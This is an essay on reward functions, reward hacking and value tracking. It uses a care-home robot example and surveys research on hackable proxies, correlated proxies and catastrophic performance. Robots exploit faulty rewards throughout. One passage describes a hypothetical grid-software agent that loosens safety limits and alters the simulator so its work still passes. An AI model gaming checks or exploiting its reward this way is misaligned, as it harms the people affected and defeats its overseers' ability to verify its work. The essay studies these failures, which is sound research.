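Nozick's conditions apply only to situations close to the actual one. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a belief is true by accident, there is a close possible situation in which the person still holds it although it is false. A reward function has to track value more widely, across all the outcomes the agent could bring about, because an agent that maximises reward looks for high-scoring outcomes however unusual they are. A television playing to an empty lounge all day may be unlike anything the designer has seen, but the robot may still find that outcome.

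Nozick, in *Philosophical Explanations*, asks whether an action could be connected to some evaluative fact the way knowledge is connected to truth. He hoped this would help explain free will but eventually concluded that it did not. *Nozick's Philosophical Explanations* (2019), a course handout, explains why the two conditions for knowledge can't be applied to action unchanged. Suppose it is permissible to give to either of two charities. Someone who gives to the first might, in very similar circumstances, have given to the second. It is then false that she would give to the first whenever doing so was permissible, but she has done nothing wrong. Nozick solves this by using a different standard in each condition: if the act were not permissible, the person wouldn't do it, and if it were mandatory, she would.

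The same allowance applies to the care home. A day with six hours of health care and four of company is exactly as good as the reverse, so if those were the only options, a robot could rightly choose either.

The handout also notes that Nozick varies only the descriptive facts, not the moral truths. To test an action, he doesn't ask what the person would have done if a different moral theory were correct. Likewise, to test a reward, we ask what would happen to it if the residents became lonelier, not if loneliness were good.

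### Agreement on the cases seen so far

If residents watch television only when they have visitors, the faulty monitor's reports may correlate perfectly with company. That correlation can disappear on the first evening a resident watches alone, even though the monitor has not changed, because correlation depends on which cases occur and how often. Whether a reward tracks the goods depends on what would happen to it if they changed, including in cases that have never occurred.

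Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this problem in three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person and scratching an itch. Each task had a known true reward, which they used to label the better attempt in more than 52,000 pairs. They then trained a model to predict these labels and used its predictions as the learned reward. On pairs it had not seen, the learned reward picked the better attempt 93% to 98% of the time.

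They then trained robots to maximise the learned reward and compared them with robots trained on the true one:

| Task | Accuracy of learned reward on new pairs | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The result was poor because the learned reward was wrong, not because the robots failed to maximise it. The reward scored these robots above the ones that did the task properly.

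The feeding task shows a failure of sensitivity. Most attempts in the data brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The learned reward depended on the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance between them. If a spoon 10 centimetres in front of the mouth counts as 10, a spoon at the mouth counts as 0 and a spoon 10 centimetres behind it counts as −10. A smaller number means a closer spoon in front of the mouth, but behind it the number keeps falling as the spoon moves away, and the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the head.

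The reaching robot's true reward depended on the distance to the target and the effort used, but its learned reward also rose with the speed of a joint, so the robot folded its arm and spun. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant features from the reward model's input, performance improved drastically. They could tell which features were irrelevant because the task came with a known true reward.

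Closer agreement with the true reward helps, but how close it has to be depends on the data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show that a learned reward can have a low error on its data and still produce an agent with large regret, which roughly means that the agent falls far short of the best it could have done by the true reward. This happens mainly because the agent moves into situations that were rare in the data. They also prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret even in the worst case, but many realistic datasets give no such protection for many ways of learning a reward. These are worst-case results, and according to a post about the paper, deep learning often does better than the worst case.

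Some researchers try to train both halves of tracking directly into a reward. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) work with reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. These models often learn to reward length or formatting, because the answers people preferred tended to be longer or better laid out. Srivastava and colleagues assume that an answer's true quality depends only on the question and on certain "causal" attributes of the answer, such as factuality and relevance, and they call everything else about the answer "spurious".

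They then add two kinds of training example. For sensitivity, a language model rewrites an answer to make one causal attribute better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. To teach the reward model to ignore length and style, they pair two answers with a question that neither addresses. Both answers are equally useless, so the reward model learns to score them as a tie. On a standard test of reward models, average accuracy rose by up to 5.4%, with larger gains on safety (13.2%) and reasoning (7.2%).

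The method is attractive because nobody has to list the spurious attributes, which could be endless. But a language model does have to list the causal ones. If it omits one, the reward model may not learn to respond to it, so the method still depends on a reasonably complete list of goods.

### The main argument

The argument that a reward function can exclude no good and still fail to track what is valuable has two premises about what each property requires and a third that connects them:

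1. Coverage constrains which outcomes or goods appear in the function.
2. Tracking constrains what the function's values depend on.
3. A function can satisfy the first constraint without satisfying the second.

So a reward function can cover every good without tracking value. The third premise needs only one example, but the function in that example must cover the goods in whichever sense is meant.

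A reward function can cover every good and still fail to track what is valuable. If covering the goods means giving every outcome a number, or excluding no good from the highest-reward outcomes, the constant reward of 7 is an example, because it never changes. If covering the goods means having a term for each one, 2h + c is an example, because it rewards them in the wrong proportions.

In the remaining sense of coverage, the reward varies with each good. The first premise is then false as it stands, because this sense already constrains what the reward depends on, which is part of sensitivity. Such a reward can go wrong in only three ways. It may depend on something other than the goods. If it doesn't, both it and V are functions of the goods alone, so they can differ only in how much each good counts (the weights) or in how the amounts are combined into a total (the form).

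The conclusion therefore still holds for this fourth sense of coverage, but more narrowly. The argument fails if we strengthen that sense again to require that the reward vary with each good in proportion to V and with nothing else. Coverage would then be the same thing as tracking, and no designer could confirm it by checking that the list of goods was complete.

### Readings that no longer move

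Suppose the care home's monitors report health and company on dials from 0 to 10. Normally each dial shows the number of hours the robot has spent on that good, and the reward is

R = √(health reading) + √(company reading)

While the dials work, R equals V, and the robot does best by splitting the day evenly, which earns a reward of 4.47. If the robot could permanently set both dials to 10 with one hour's work, doing so would make R equal 2√10, or 6.32, which is more than it could earn on any day when the dials work.

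Once the robot has set the dials, the reward no longer depends on health or company. It is 6.32 however the robot spends the remaining nine hours, whereas V is 4.24 if the robot gives 4.5 hours to each good and 0 if it stands in a corridor. Yet the reward excludes neither good. It has a term for each and a number for every outcome, and even its highest value is compatible with plenty of both.

The reward then neither encourages nor discourages providing the goods. If it left out company altogether, the robot would take time away from company because health care would earn more reward. Here, every activity earns the same reward during the last nine hours. Some residents might still benefit by luck, for example if the robot continued its rounds out of habit.

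Relying on that would be unwise. If the reward included a tiny penalty for using electricity, standing still would become the best use of those nine hours. If the dials slipped back unless the robot held them, holding them would compete with caring for the residents. Indifference does not protect the goods from any other consideration that affects the reward.

### A worthless counter

In the next case, the reward measures health and company perfectly but also pays for something else. The home has a counter that goes up by 1 for every hour the robot spends pressing a button. The counter does nothing for anyone. If b is the number of hours spent on it, and h + c + b is at most 10, the reward is

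R = √h + √c + b

This function covers the goods in all four senses. It gives every outcome a number, has a term for each good, rises with every increase in either, and, as shown below, is highest at an outcome that contains some of both. R equals V on every day that the robot leaves the counter alone, so a designer who had seen only such days would find no fault with R.

To maximise R, the robot compares what a little more time on each activity would add. The counter always pays 1 an hour. Health care pays at a rate of 1/(2√h) an hour, which is high at first and falls as h grows. The two rates are equal when

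1/(2√h) = 1, so √h = 1/2 and h = 1/4

The same is true of company. The robot therefore gives fifteen minutes to health care, fifteen minutes to company and nine and a half hours to the counter. R is 0.5 + 0.5 + 9.5, or 10.5. V is 1, less than a quarter of the 4.47 the residents could have had.

This reward gives health and company the right form and the right relative weights, and the whole loss comes from the counter. Unlike the stuck dials, the counter takes up time the robot could spend on health and company, so the reward gives the robot a reason to neglect the residents.

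The size of the loss depends on how much reward the counter gives. At 0.3 an hour, the robot would give about 2.8 hours to each good, and V would be 3.33. At 0.2 an hour, it would ignore the counter, because even on an evenly split day a little more care still adds reward at about 0.22 an hour. The reward would still fail to track V, but the robot would choose the best possible day. So failing to track V doesn't always cause harm, but a designer who relies on this has to know how much reward every irrelevant activity gives, including ones the robot has not yet discovered.

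### Wrong weights and wrong form

A reward that depends only on the goods can still get their weights or form wrong. If R is 2√h + √c, it has the right form but gives health double weight. The robot then spends eight hours on health care and two on company, and V is 4.24, a loss of only 0.23. If R is h² + c², the weights are equal but the form is wrong, because each extra hour on the same good adds more reward than the last. The robot then spends all ten hours on either one of the goods, and V falls to 3.16.

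These examples suggest that wrong weights may often do less damage than wrong form, and there is some experimental support for this. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty rewards for simulated traffic, a simulated epidemic, blood glucose control and a video game. They classify four as misweightings, which measure the right things but give them the wrong relative importance. Four are ontological errors, which use different measures to capture the same concept. One is an error of scope, which measures the right thing in too small an area. When they made the agents' models larger, the true reward fell for one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors and the error of scope.

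Nine cases are weak evidence. Two of the three harmful ontological errors also left out a cost that the true reward included (the political cost of restrictions in the epidemic and the economic cost of treating the patient), so they are errors of omission as much as errors of form. One of the three cases that looked harmless, a misweighted reward in the video game, did reduce the true reward when the agent trained for long enough.

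The traffic case is the clearest example of a substitute that looks equivalent. The designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed. Cars joining a highway slow down the many cars already on it, so an agent controlling a car on the ramp can raise the average speed by staying there, but then its passengers don't get to work. Faster traffic usually means shorter commutes, and Pan and colleagues report that most of their faulty rewards correlated strongly with the true ones.

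### Does a ranking leave out the reason?

One objection is that a reward function can rank outcomes correctly without representing why any of them is good. Perhaps a function that gets the order right for no reason shouldn't count as tracking value.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. A utility function can assign high numbers to being vaccinated and to being free of flu, but it can't represent that she values being vaccinated because she values being free of flu.

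An outcome such as "being vaccinated" is incomplete because it covers every way things might go for a vaccinated person, so its value already includes a forecast. De Font-Reaulx provides a formula that separates this forecast from the outcome's intrinsic value. The value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the changes it makes to the chances of other things the person values, each weighted by its value. Suppose having flu is worth −10 to Miriam, and vaccination cuts her risk from 30% to 10%. If vaccination has no intrinsic value for her, it is worth 0.2 × 10, or 2. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing because it would not change her risk.

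When rewards are assigned to complete outcomes, we can distinguish intrinsic from instrumental goods by the numbers alone. For example, two winters might differ only in whether Miriam is vaccinated, and she stays well in both. If she ranks them equally, vaccination has no intrinsic value for her. This is the sensitivity test again, in which we change one thing, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the number changes. A reward that tracks value changes with intrinsic goods, and with instrumental goods only through their effects, so it captures the most important part of why an outcome is good.

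Some reasons for acting may also be part of the outcome. If a visit is worth more to a resident when the visitor comes out of affection than out of duty, then V depends on the visitor's motive, and a reward that doesn't depend on the motive leaves out something that matters.

The objection has more force for a machine that must learn V from a limited number of examples. Suppose the robot learns that residents value a daily walk to the garden, and then the garden closes. Whether it should replace the walk with exercise or with conversation depends on why they valued it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are too "thin" a basis for AI systems because they record that one option is better but not why. Without the reasons, a system is unlikely to extend someone's preferences to new options in ways the person would endorse.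 They suggest modelling human decisions in three stages. People evaluate the options under separate concepts such as health or beauty, weigh the results against one another where they can, and then decide. A robot that kept those stages separate would have a better chance of finding a reward that tracks V, but whether the reward does track V still depends on how it varies with the goods.

### Does it matter where the function came from?

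There is also an opposite objection. Suppose a designer copied a function from an old manual, or produced it with a random number generator, and it equals V on every possible outcome. It seems odd to deny that the function tracks value merely because of its history.

The objection is right that a function that matches V on every possible outcome meets both halves of the definition, however it came about. Those outcomes include every one in which the residents are lonelier or healthier than they are, so the function changes whenever V does and at no other time.

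But a function that matches V on every outcome anyone has checked may not match it on all possible outcomes, as the feeding robot showed. Some functions also can't match V everywhere, whatever their origin. With the dials stuck at 10, a good day and an empty day produce the same readings, so no function of the readings alone can equal V on both.

The function's origin does matter to anyone deciding whether to trust it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still happen to be true, but you no longer have any justification for it, because the process that produced it had nothing to do with where baobabs grow. Similarly, a randomly generated reward function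 might track value perfectly, but its designer would have no reason to think so.

Evolutionary debunking arguments apply this reasoning to human values. Natural selection shaped many of the things people care about, and it favours whatever helps organisms reproduce. Sharon Street argues that we have no reason to believe that knowing moral truths would have helped. If she is right, a match between our values and those truths would be a remarkable coincidence. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, notes that Street's and Joyce's arguments depend on moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of minds and language.

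Designers write reward functions or train them on human judgements, so any such error in human values could pass into the reward. A learned reward could match human preferences perfectly and still fail to track what is valuable, if the preferences don't track it. Dale and Saad point out that telling the machine to follow whichever moral theory is true doesn't avoid the problem, because choosing that instruction is also a moral judgement, and the argument casts doubt on moral judgements too.

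Dale and Saad don't claim that the argument succeeds. They call the standing of debunking arguments "extremely controversial", and some critics say that the same reasoning would undermine too many other beliefs. The argument is also less threatening if moral facts depend on human attitudes. Evolution would then have shaped the facts along with our beliefs about them, much as different attitudes to etiquette would have led to different facts about etiquette. Even so, people could be wrong about what they would endorse on reflection, and evidence about evolution could show that they were.

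Arguments against particular values seem more plausible than arguments against all of them at once. Philosophers have tried to debunk retribution, egoism and the preference for our own species. Such an argument may change only the relative weights of goods, without adding or removing any. Suppose a designer gave more weight to the loneliness of residents who resembled the designer, then came to believe that this preference was only a leftover of ancestral group loyalty. The reward would already include a term for every resident's company, so correcting it would mean changing some coefficients.

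## How optimisation widens a gap between reward and value

How much of V the residents lose depends on what the robot does to raise its reward. They lose little when the reward gives health double weight, but most of V when the robot is rewarded for pressing the worthless button.

Suppose the robot starts with an even split and then discovers the counter. When it has moved two hours to the button, its reward has risen from 4.47 to 6.00 and V has fallen to 4.00. At five hours moved, the reward is 8.16 and V is 3.16, and at nine and a half hours the reward is 10.50 and V is 1.00. Each step raises the reward and makes the residents worse off. If the robot had stopped after moving two hours, perhaps because its designers ended training early, it would have done little harm with the same faulty reward.

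### Hackable pairs of reward functions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimising a proxy could make things worse. For a policy π, let J₁(π) be the expected total of one reward function and J₂(π) the expected total of another. The two functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

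J₁(π′) > J₁(π) and J₂(π′) < J₂(π)

A pair of reward functions is hackable if some change of policy raises the reward under one and lowers it under the other, and unhackable if no such change exists. The definition covers every pair of policies, including poor ones, because training often fails to find the best policy and nobody can predict which policies it will pass through.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it favours cleaning the attic (worth 1) over cleaning the other two rooms (worth 2). Giving rooms the wrong weights doesn't always make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. But if the kitchen is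 worth 3, the same proxy wrongly favours cleaning the attic and bedroom over cleaning the kitchen alone.

In these examples the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. Allowing stochastic policies, which choose at random with set probabilities, removes nearly all the safe cases. Skalse and colleagues prove that on the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same expected total. Under the proxy that leaves out the kitchen, cleaning just the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. A policy with a 90% chance of cleaning both the attic and the kitchen, and a 10% chance of cleaning nothing, has an expected proxy reward of 0.9 and an expected true reward of 1.8. Switching from this policy to cleaning just the attic raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

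The proof is easiest to follow when the agent can pick a whole policy at random and stick to it. V and V² rank days in the same order, from a day without care (0 under both) to the best day (4.47 under V and 20 under V²). A day with four hours of health care and one of company scores 3 under V and 9 under V². Under V, this day is as good as a gamble with a 67% chance of the best day and a 33% chance of a day without care. Under V², it is as good as a gamble with a 45% chance of the best day. A gamble halfway between, at 56%, has an expected V of 2.51 and an expected V² of 11.2, so swapping the certain day for it lowers V and raises V². The same construction works whenever two functions match some policy to different gambles, so an unhackable pair must match every policy to the same gamble.

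Skalse and colleagues prove the result for policies that choose actions based only on the current state, using the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. The result holds for any set of these policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the agent can adjust all its action probabilities a little in every direction. It still holds if we consider only policies that score almost as well as possible under the reward, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain open sets.

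In the care home, where the robot chooses one day at a time, a reward ranks all gambles the same way V does only if it tracks V. So if the robot can randomise freely, any reward that varies but only partly tracks V is hackable.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Language models choose their words at random, but they probably don't satisfy the open-set condition. A neural network usually has far fewer adjustable parameters than situations it could face, so it can't adjust its behaviour in each one independently. Some infinite sets of policies that contain no open set allow unhackable proxies and others don't, so the theorem doesn't settle whether a particular network allows one. Skalse and colleagues nevertheless think learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable".

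### Unhackable rewards that track nothing

A constant reward is unhackable with every other reward function. If the robot receives 7 whatever it does, no change of policy raises its reward, so none can raise it while lowering V, but the reward still tracks nothing. The stuck dials have the same effect once the robot has set them. Unhackability guarantees only that raising the reward won't lower V. The reward may never rise, or it may stay the same while V falls sharply.

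Less trivial examples of unhackable pairs exist when the set of policies is finite, for instance when a robot has finitely many states and never randomises. Suppose the robot must choose between a day split evenly, a day of health care alone, and a day without care. A reward of 1 for any care and 0 for none never reverses V's ordering of these days, so the pair is unhackable. But it leaves the robot indifferent between the even split, which has a value of 4.47, and health care alone, which has a value of 3.16.

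Skalse and colleagues claimed that such a proxy exists for any true reward and any finite set with at least two policies that differ in how often they take some action in some state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this holds only if the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one straight line. A policy's visit counts are how often it is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Two points always lie on a line, so the original claim fails for any set of two policies. A reward that isn't constant ranks one of the two above the other, so any other reward gives the same ranking, reverses it or is constant. The correction is minor, since three policies are usually enough to avoid the problem. The paper also confirms the theorem about stochastic policies by a different proof.

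Whether a reward function is hackable can depend on which policies are compared. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected reward is not hackable relative to a set of two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the corrected reward. This result is useful if those are the only candidates for deployment, but it doesn't cover policies that training might produce along the way.

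Hackability is also a poor measure of danger. A proxy can be hackable because of behaviour that earns a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, but the possibility alone would make its reward hackable. They acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking.

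### Correlation under a reference policy

A more forgiving standard would allow the reward to differ from V by a limited amount. If the two never differ by more than 0.1 on any day, raising the reward can never lower V by as much as 0.2. But the limit has to hold on every day the robot's actions could produce, and the counter alone can create a difference of 9.5.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy, such as the one a system follows before further training. A proxy is r-correlated with the true reward if the two have a positive correlation r, measured only over the states and actions the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition excludes proxies that were unrelated to the goal from the start, as well as results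 that are imperfect but no worse than the reference policy's.

In the care home, suppose there are three kinds of day:

- On a good day, residents get four hours of health care and four of company, so the reward and V are both 4.
- On a thin day, they get one hour of each, so both are 2.
- On a counter day, the reward is 10.5 and V is 1.

The reference policy produces a good day half the time, a counter day once in a thousand days, and a thin day otherwise. Under that policy, the reward and V have a correlation of 0.96. But a robot that maximises the reward chooses the counter every day, and average V falls from 3.00 to 1.00.

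The remedy is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. *Correlated Proxies* subtracts

σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²

from the average reward, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy. For this example, χ² is the sum over the three kinds of day of p²/q, minus 1, where p is how often the new policy chooses that day and q is how often the reference policy does. The penalty is large if the robot does often what the reference policy did rarely:

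| Policy | Average reward | Penalty | Reward minus penalty | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 3.01 | 0 | 3.01 | 3.00 |
| Always a good day | 4.00 | 0.30 | 3.70 | 4.00 |
| Always a counter day | 10.50 | 9.47 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| 97% good days, 3% counter days | 4.21 | 0.41 | 3.80 | 3.90 |

The last policy is the best under the penalised reward. The robot still plays with the counter about thirty times as often as before, but the residents are much better off.

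If the reference policy had never used the counter, the correlation would have been exactly 1 and would have contained no information about the counter. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) make this criticism more generally in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. The correlation places no limit on the true reward in states the reference policy never visits, and a strong optimiser may find its highest rewards there. They also call the method's guarantee against the worst possible proxy weak, because the method trains the agent on one fixed proxy and the designer is rarely sure how well that proxy correlates with the true reward.

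Their alternative trains the agent to do as well as it can under the worst of all reward functions that have correlation r with the proxy. In five test environments, this method had better worst-case results than the earlier one. They prove a lower bound on how much the agent improves on the reference policy, but the bound assumes that the true reward has correlation r with the proxy and that the agent never does anything the reference policy never did. Developers often keep language models close to an earlier version during reinforcement learning, which partly meets the second condition. An agent meant to discover strategies the reference policy never used can't meet it.

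### Means rewarded as ends

An optimiser can also go badly wrong when the reward assigns exactly the right value to the only intrinsic good. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, constructs a world with three states. The agent waits in a common state, passes through an instrumental goal at some loss, and then reaches a terminal goal, which the designer wants. In the first two states it can stay or try to move on, and the terminal goal always leads back to the common state. An attempt to move on from the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε.

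| State | True reward | Mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | M/20 |
| Terminal goal | M | M |

In the care home, the terminal goal might be an outing the residents love, and the instrumental goal might be packing for it. The common state might be waiting for a suitable day. Because the designer knows that packing leads to outings, they mistakenly add a small reward for packing.

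Let M be 100 and ε be 1/98. On average, the agent waits 98 steps, packs for one and enjoys the outing for one, so a full round takes 100 steps. The true reward for a round is 99, or 0.99 a step, and no other policy does better. Under the mistaken reward, a round earns 105, or 1.05 a step, but packing earns 5 a step, so the best policy is to reach the packing stage and stay there forever. Its true reward is −1 a step, the lowest possible in this world. Packing forever earns more mistaken reward than going on outings because the agent collects the small bonus at every step, whereas each outing is followed by a long wait.

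This reward includes every terminal good and underrates none. Its only fault is that it rises when the agent packs, although packing has no intrinsic value. This is irrelevant dependence, as with the counter, but it is more tempting for a designer because packing is useful.

The paper proves that the result doesn't depend on this particular bonus. Let W be the value of a state in the reinforcement-learning sense, meaning how much reward the agent can expect from there onwards, compared with the average. A reward conflates means and ends to degree β if, apart from scaling and adding a constant, it equals

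(1 − β) × true reward + β × W

The best policy under the mistaken reward earns −1 per step when M is large enough and ε is small enough, as long as β stays above some fixed level, however small.

Human feedback can produce such a reward. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. A common way to learn rewards assumes that when people compare two short clips of behaviour, they judge only what happens in the clips. If they also consider what each clip will probably lead to, the method can learn W instead of the true reward. The paper proves this for unlimited data, when each comparison shows two single steps from the same state and the comparisons link all the states. In the three-state world with ε at 1/98, the learned reward leads to the worst policy whenever M is above about 1.01, even if the goal is worth only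 slightly more than the penalty for reaching it.

These theorems concern one small world and an agent that maximises its average reward forever. Real agents often have a deadline, and the true reward they earn can depend heavily on how far off it is. With ten steps left, an agent at the packing stage would pack for nine and take the residents out on the last, for a true reward of 91. With a thousand steps left, it would pack for 999 and end at −899. According to the paper, similar trouble is likely wherever the agent can seldom revisit what is really rewarding but can easily stay at a step towards it that lowers the true reward. The paper gives no general theorem, and it describes real learned rewards as unlikely to fit its exact definition of conflation.

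### Mediocre results and catastrophes

An average of −1 is the worst possible result in a world of three states, but it isn't necessarily a disaster. Even the theorem that omitting a good can drive utility arbitrarily low assumes that utility has no lower bound. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that most theory compares an agent's performance with the best possible outcome, so it can't distinguish a useful but imperfect agent from a harmful one. The worst possible outcome isn't the right comparison either, because people usually worry that an agent will be indifferent to what they want, and a capable agent that set out to harm them could do much more harm than an indifferent one.

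They use two other reference points. The baseline value B is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value O is the expected value of a course of events unrelated to anyone's preferences, drawn from the simplest such distribution (the one with the shortest computer program). For a number η between 0 and 1, performance is η-catastrophic if it is no higher than

B − η(B − O)

So η measures the share of the difference between the present world and an arbitrary one that the agent destroys. A robot that breaks a vase falls only slightly below B.

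The main illustration is the computer game Minecraft, where players build with blocks. Someone has spent a long time building a city and can deploy an AI to help. A very short program can describe a course of events in which every block is random, and the result would almost certainly contain no city. That is still better than the worst case, which might be a city of spider-shaped buildings if the designer is afraid of spiders. The argument that every equally simple distribution would also be catastrophic is informal but plausible, because describing a good city takes more than a few symbols.

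Suppose the care home's robot replaces staff who now provide two hours of health care and two of company, so that B is 2.83, and let O, the value of a day without care, be 0. A robot that maximises 2h + c improves on this by raising V to 3.16. The robot with the counter lowers V to 1.00, destroying about 65% of what the residents had, and a robot that fixes the dials and then stands in a corridor destroys all of it. If the robot only added to the staff's work, none of these rewards could cause a catastrophe, because the robot couldn't take away what the residents already have. A faulty reward therefore becomes dangerous when the agent can take away existing benefits and those benefits are large.

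The definition doesn't predict when an agent will cause a catastrophe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by the same three researchers, tries to. It considers an agent that judges only outcomes and chooses the best policy under a fixed proxy. It then asks how many bits of information about the designer's preferences the proxy must contain for the agent to stay above a safety threshold. In the simplest case, each outcome is safe with a small probability p, an agent can bring about any given outcome with probability a, and the threshold is a probability t that the result is safe. The proxy must then contain at least

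(1/a) × [t log₂(t/p) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − p))]

bits. The part in brackets reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/a is there because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, and so has to identify enough safe ones to have a fallback when most are out of reach.

If p is one in a thousand, t is one half and a is one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. The paper's pessimism depends on much larger numbers. For an agent that maintains a company's software, it suggests that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of them. The size of these estimates matters more than the form of the theorem, and it depends on assumptions that real cases seem to violate:

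| The theorem assumes | In practice |
|---|---|
| Knowing how good one outcome is tells the designer nothing about any other. | Similar outcomes often have similar value. The short formula √h + √c settles the value of every possible day in the care home. |
| What is good is independent of what the agent can bring about. | People evolved to want some things their surroundings supply, such as oxygen. |
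| The designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment. | Designers often revise a reward after seeing what it leads to. |
| The agent knows its environment and finds the best policy under the proxy. | Training usually stops earlier, and most deployed systems no longer explicitly optimise a reward. |

A further theorem relaxes the first assumption by letting groups of outcomes share the same value, though different groups remain independent. The paper argues that this barely helps, because if one outcome in a group is out of reach, similar ones probably are too. That seems doubtful for broad groups. For example, almost any care home could have a day on which the residents have company, so *a* would be close to 1 for the group of all such days.

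The paper's threshold also rests on a comparison between the value of the best policy chosen without any information and the value an expert optimiser would achieve with an unrelated reward. Marklund and colleagues, who wrote the paper, now call the second kind of reference point problematic because it depends on what such an optimiser would actually do.

The mechanism is still credible without the theorem. The paper describes a hypothetical coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing safety simulations. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading passes a limit. A weak agent might fix a few bugs, but a strong one could loosen the limits and then alter the simulator so that the software still passes, which would risk a catastrophic blackout. Designers could forbid either change once they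 knew of it, but they would have to anticipate all the other harmful changes too.

In that example, greater capability turns a useful agent into a dangerous one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also proves a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. As long as a proxy can contain some information about the designer's preferences, however little, there is a proxy and a limit on optimisation that together do better than the best uninformed policy. The proof assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others. Early stopping and penalties for deviating from a reference policy are practical ways to impose such a limit. But the theorem shows only that a suitable limit exists, and designers who can't measure V may not notice that they have passed it until V has fallen.

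## Whether the reward itself could be the good

When the care home's robot sets both dials to 10, its reward rises to 6.32. So far we have treated that reward as worth nothing in itself and counted only what happened to the residents. A hedonist could object that if pleasure is the only intrinsic good, and a high reward is pleasant for the robot, then the robot has produced something good even though nobody else benefits.

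Philosophers have argued about a human version of this case since the 1970s.

### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who can give people any experience they want. The user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain, has the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend, and believes it is really happening. Every two years the user comes out briefly to choose the next two years of experiences from a large library. Everyone can plug in, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others.

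Nozick thinks we would refuse to plug into an experience machine. We want to do things, not just to have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, but there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years floating in the machine's tank is brave or kind. The machine also confines its users to a world made by people.

Weijers and Nicholls (2018) break the argument into premises, as does the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

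1. A life in the machine can contain more pleasure than a life in reality.
2. If pleasure were the only thing that is good for a person in itself, the machine life would then be better for that person.
3. Even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality.
4. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
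5. The best explanation of why it matters to so many people is that it is good for its own sake.

So pleasure is not the only thing that is good for a person in itself. The argument works equally well against any theory on which a person's well-being depends only on how their life feels from the inside.

The last two premises appeal to explanations because value doesn't follow from preference alone. Most people value wealth, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but someone who doesn't value it isn't necessarily mistaken. An argument from the best explanation is vulnerable because somebody may find a better explanation, though many philosophers didn't expect anyone to find one here. Dan Weijers, who has run several surveys on the experience machine, found 28 scholars who had written that it refutes hedonism or similar theories.

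### What a hedonist can reply

One reply is that people who refuse the machine are not answering the question. Some of them worry that it will break down, although Nozick's description rules this out. Others think of their families. In a study by Guido Löhr, one philosopher said they refused because their girlfriend would be sad. Löhr found misunderstandings like these in the answers of 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the non-philosophers who did. Some such classifications are debatable. Weijers treated calling the machine unnatural as a sign of an overactive imagination, but its artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

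A hedonist can also say that contact with reality is an instrumental good. People with accurate beliefs and real friends are usually happier than people who are deceived. People might therefore learn to care about reality because it leads to pleasure, and keep caring about it in an imaginary case where it doesn't. This would be the same mistake as rewarding the robot for packing because packing leads to outings.

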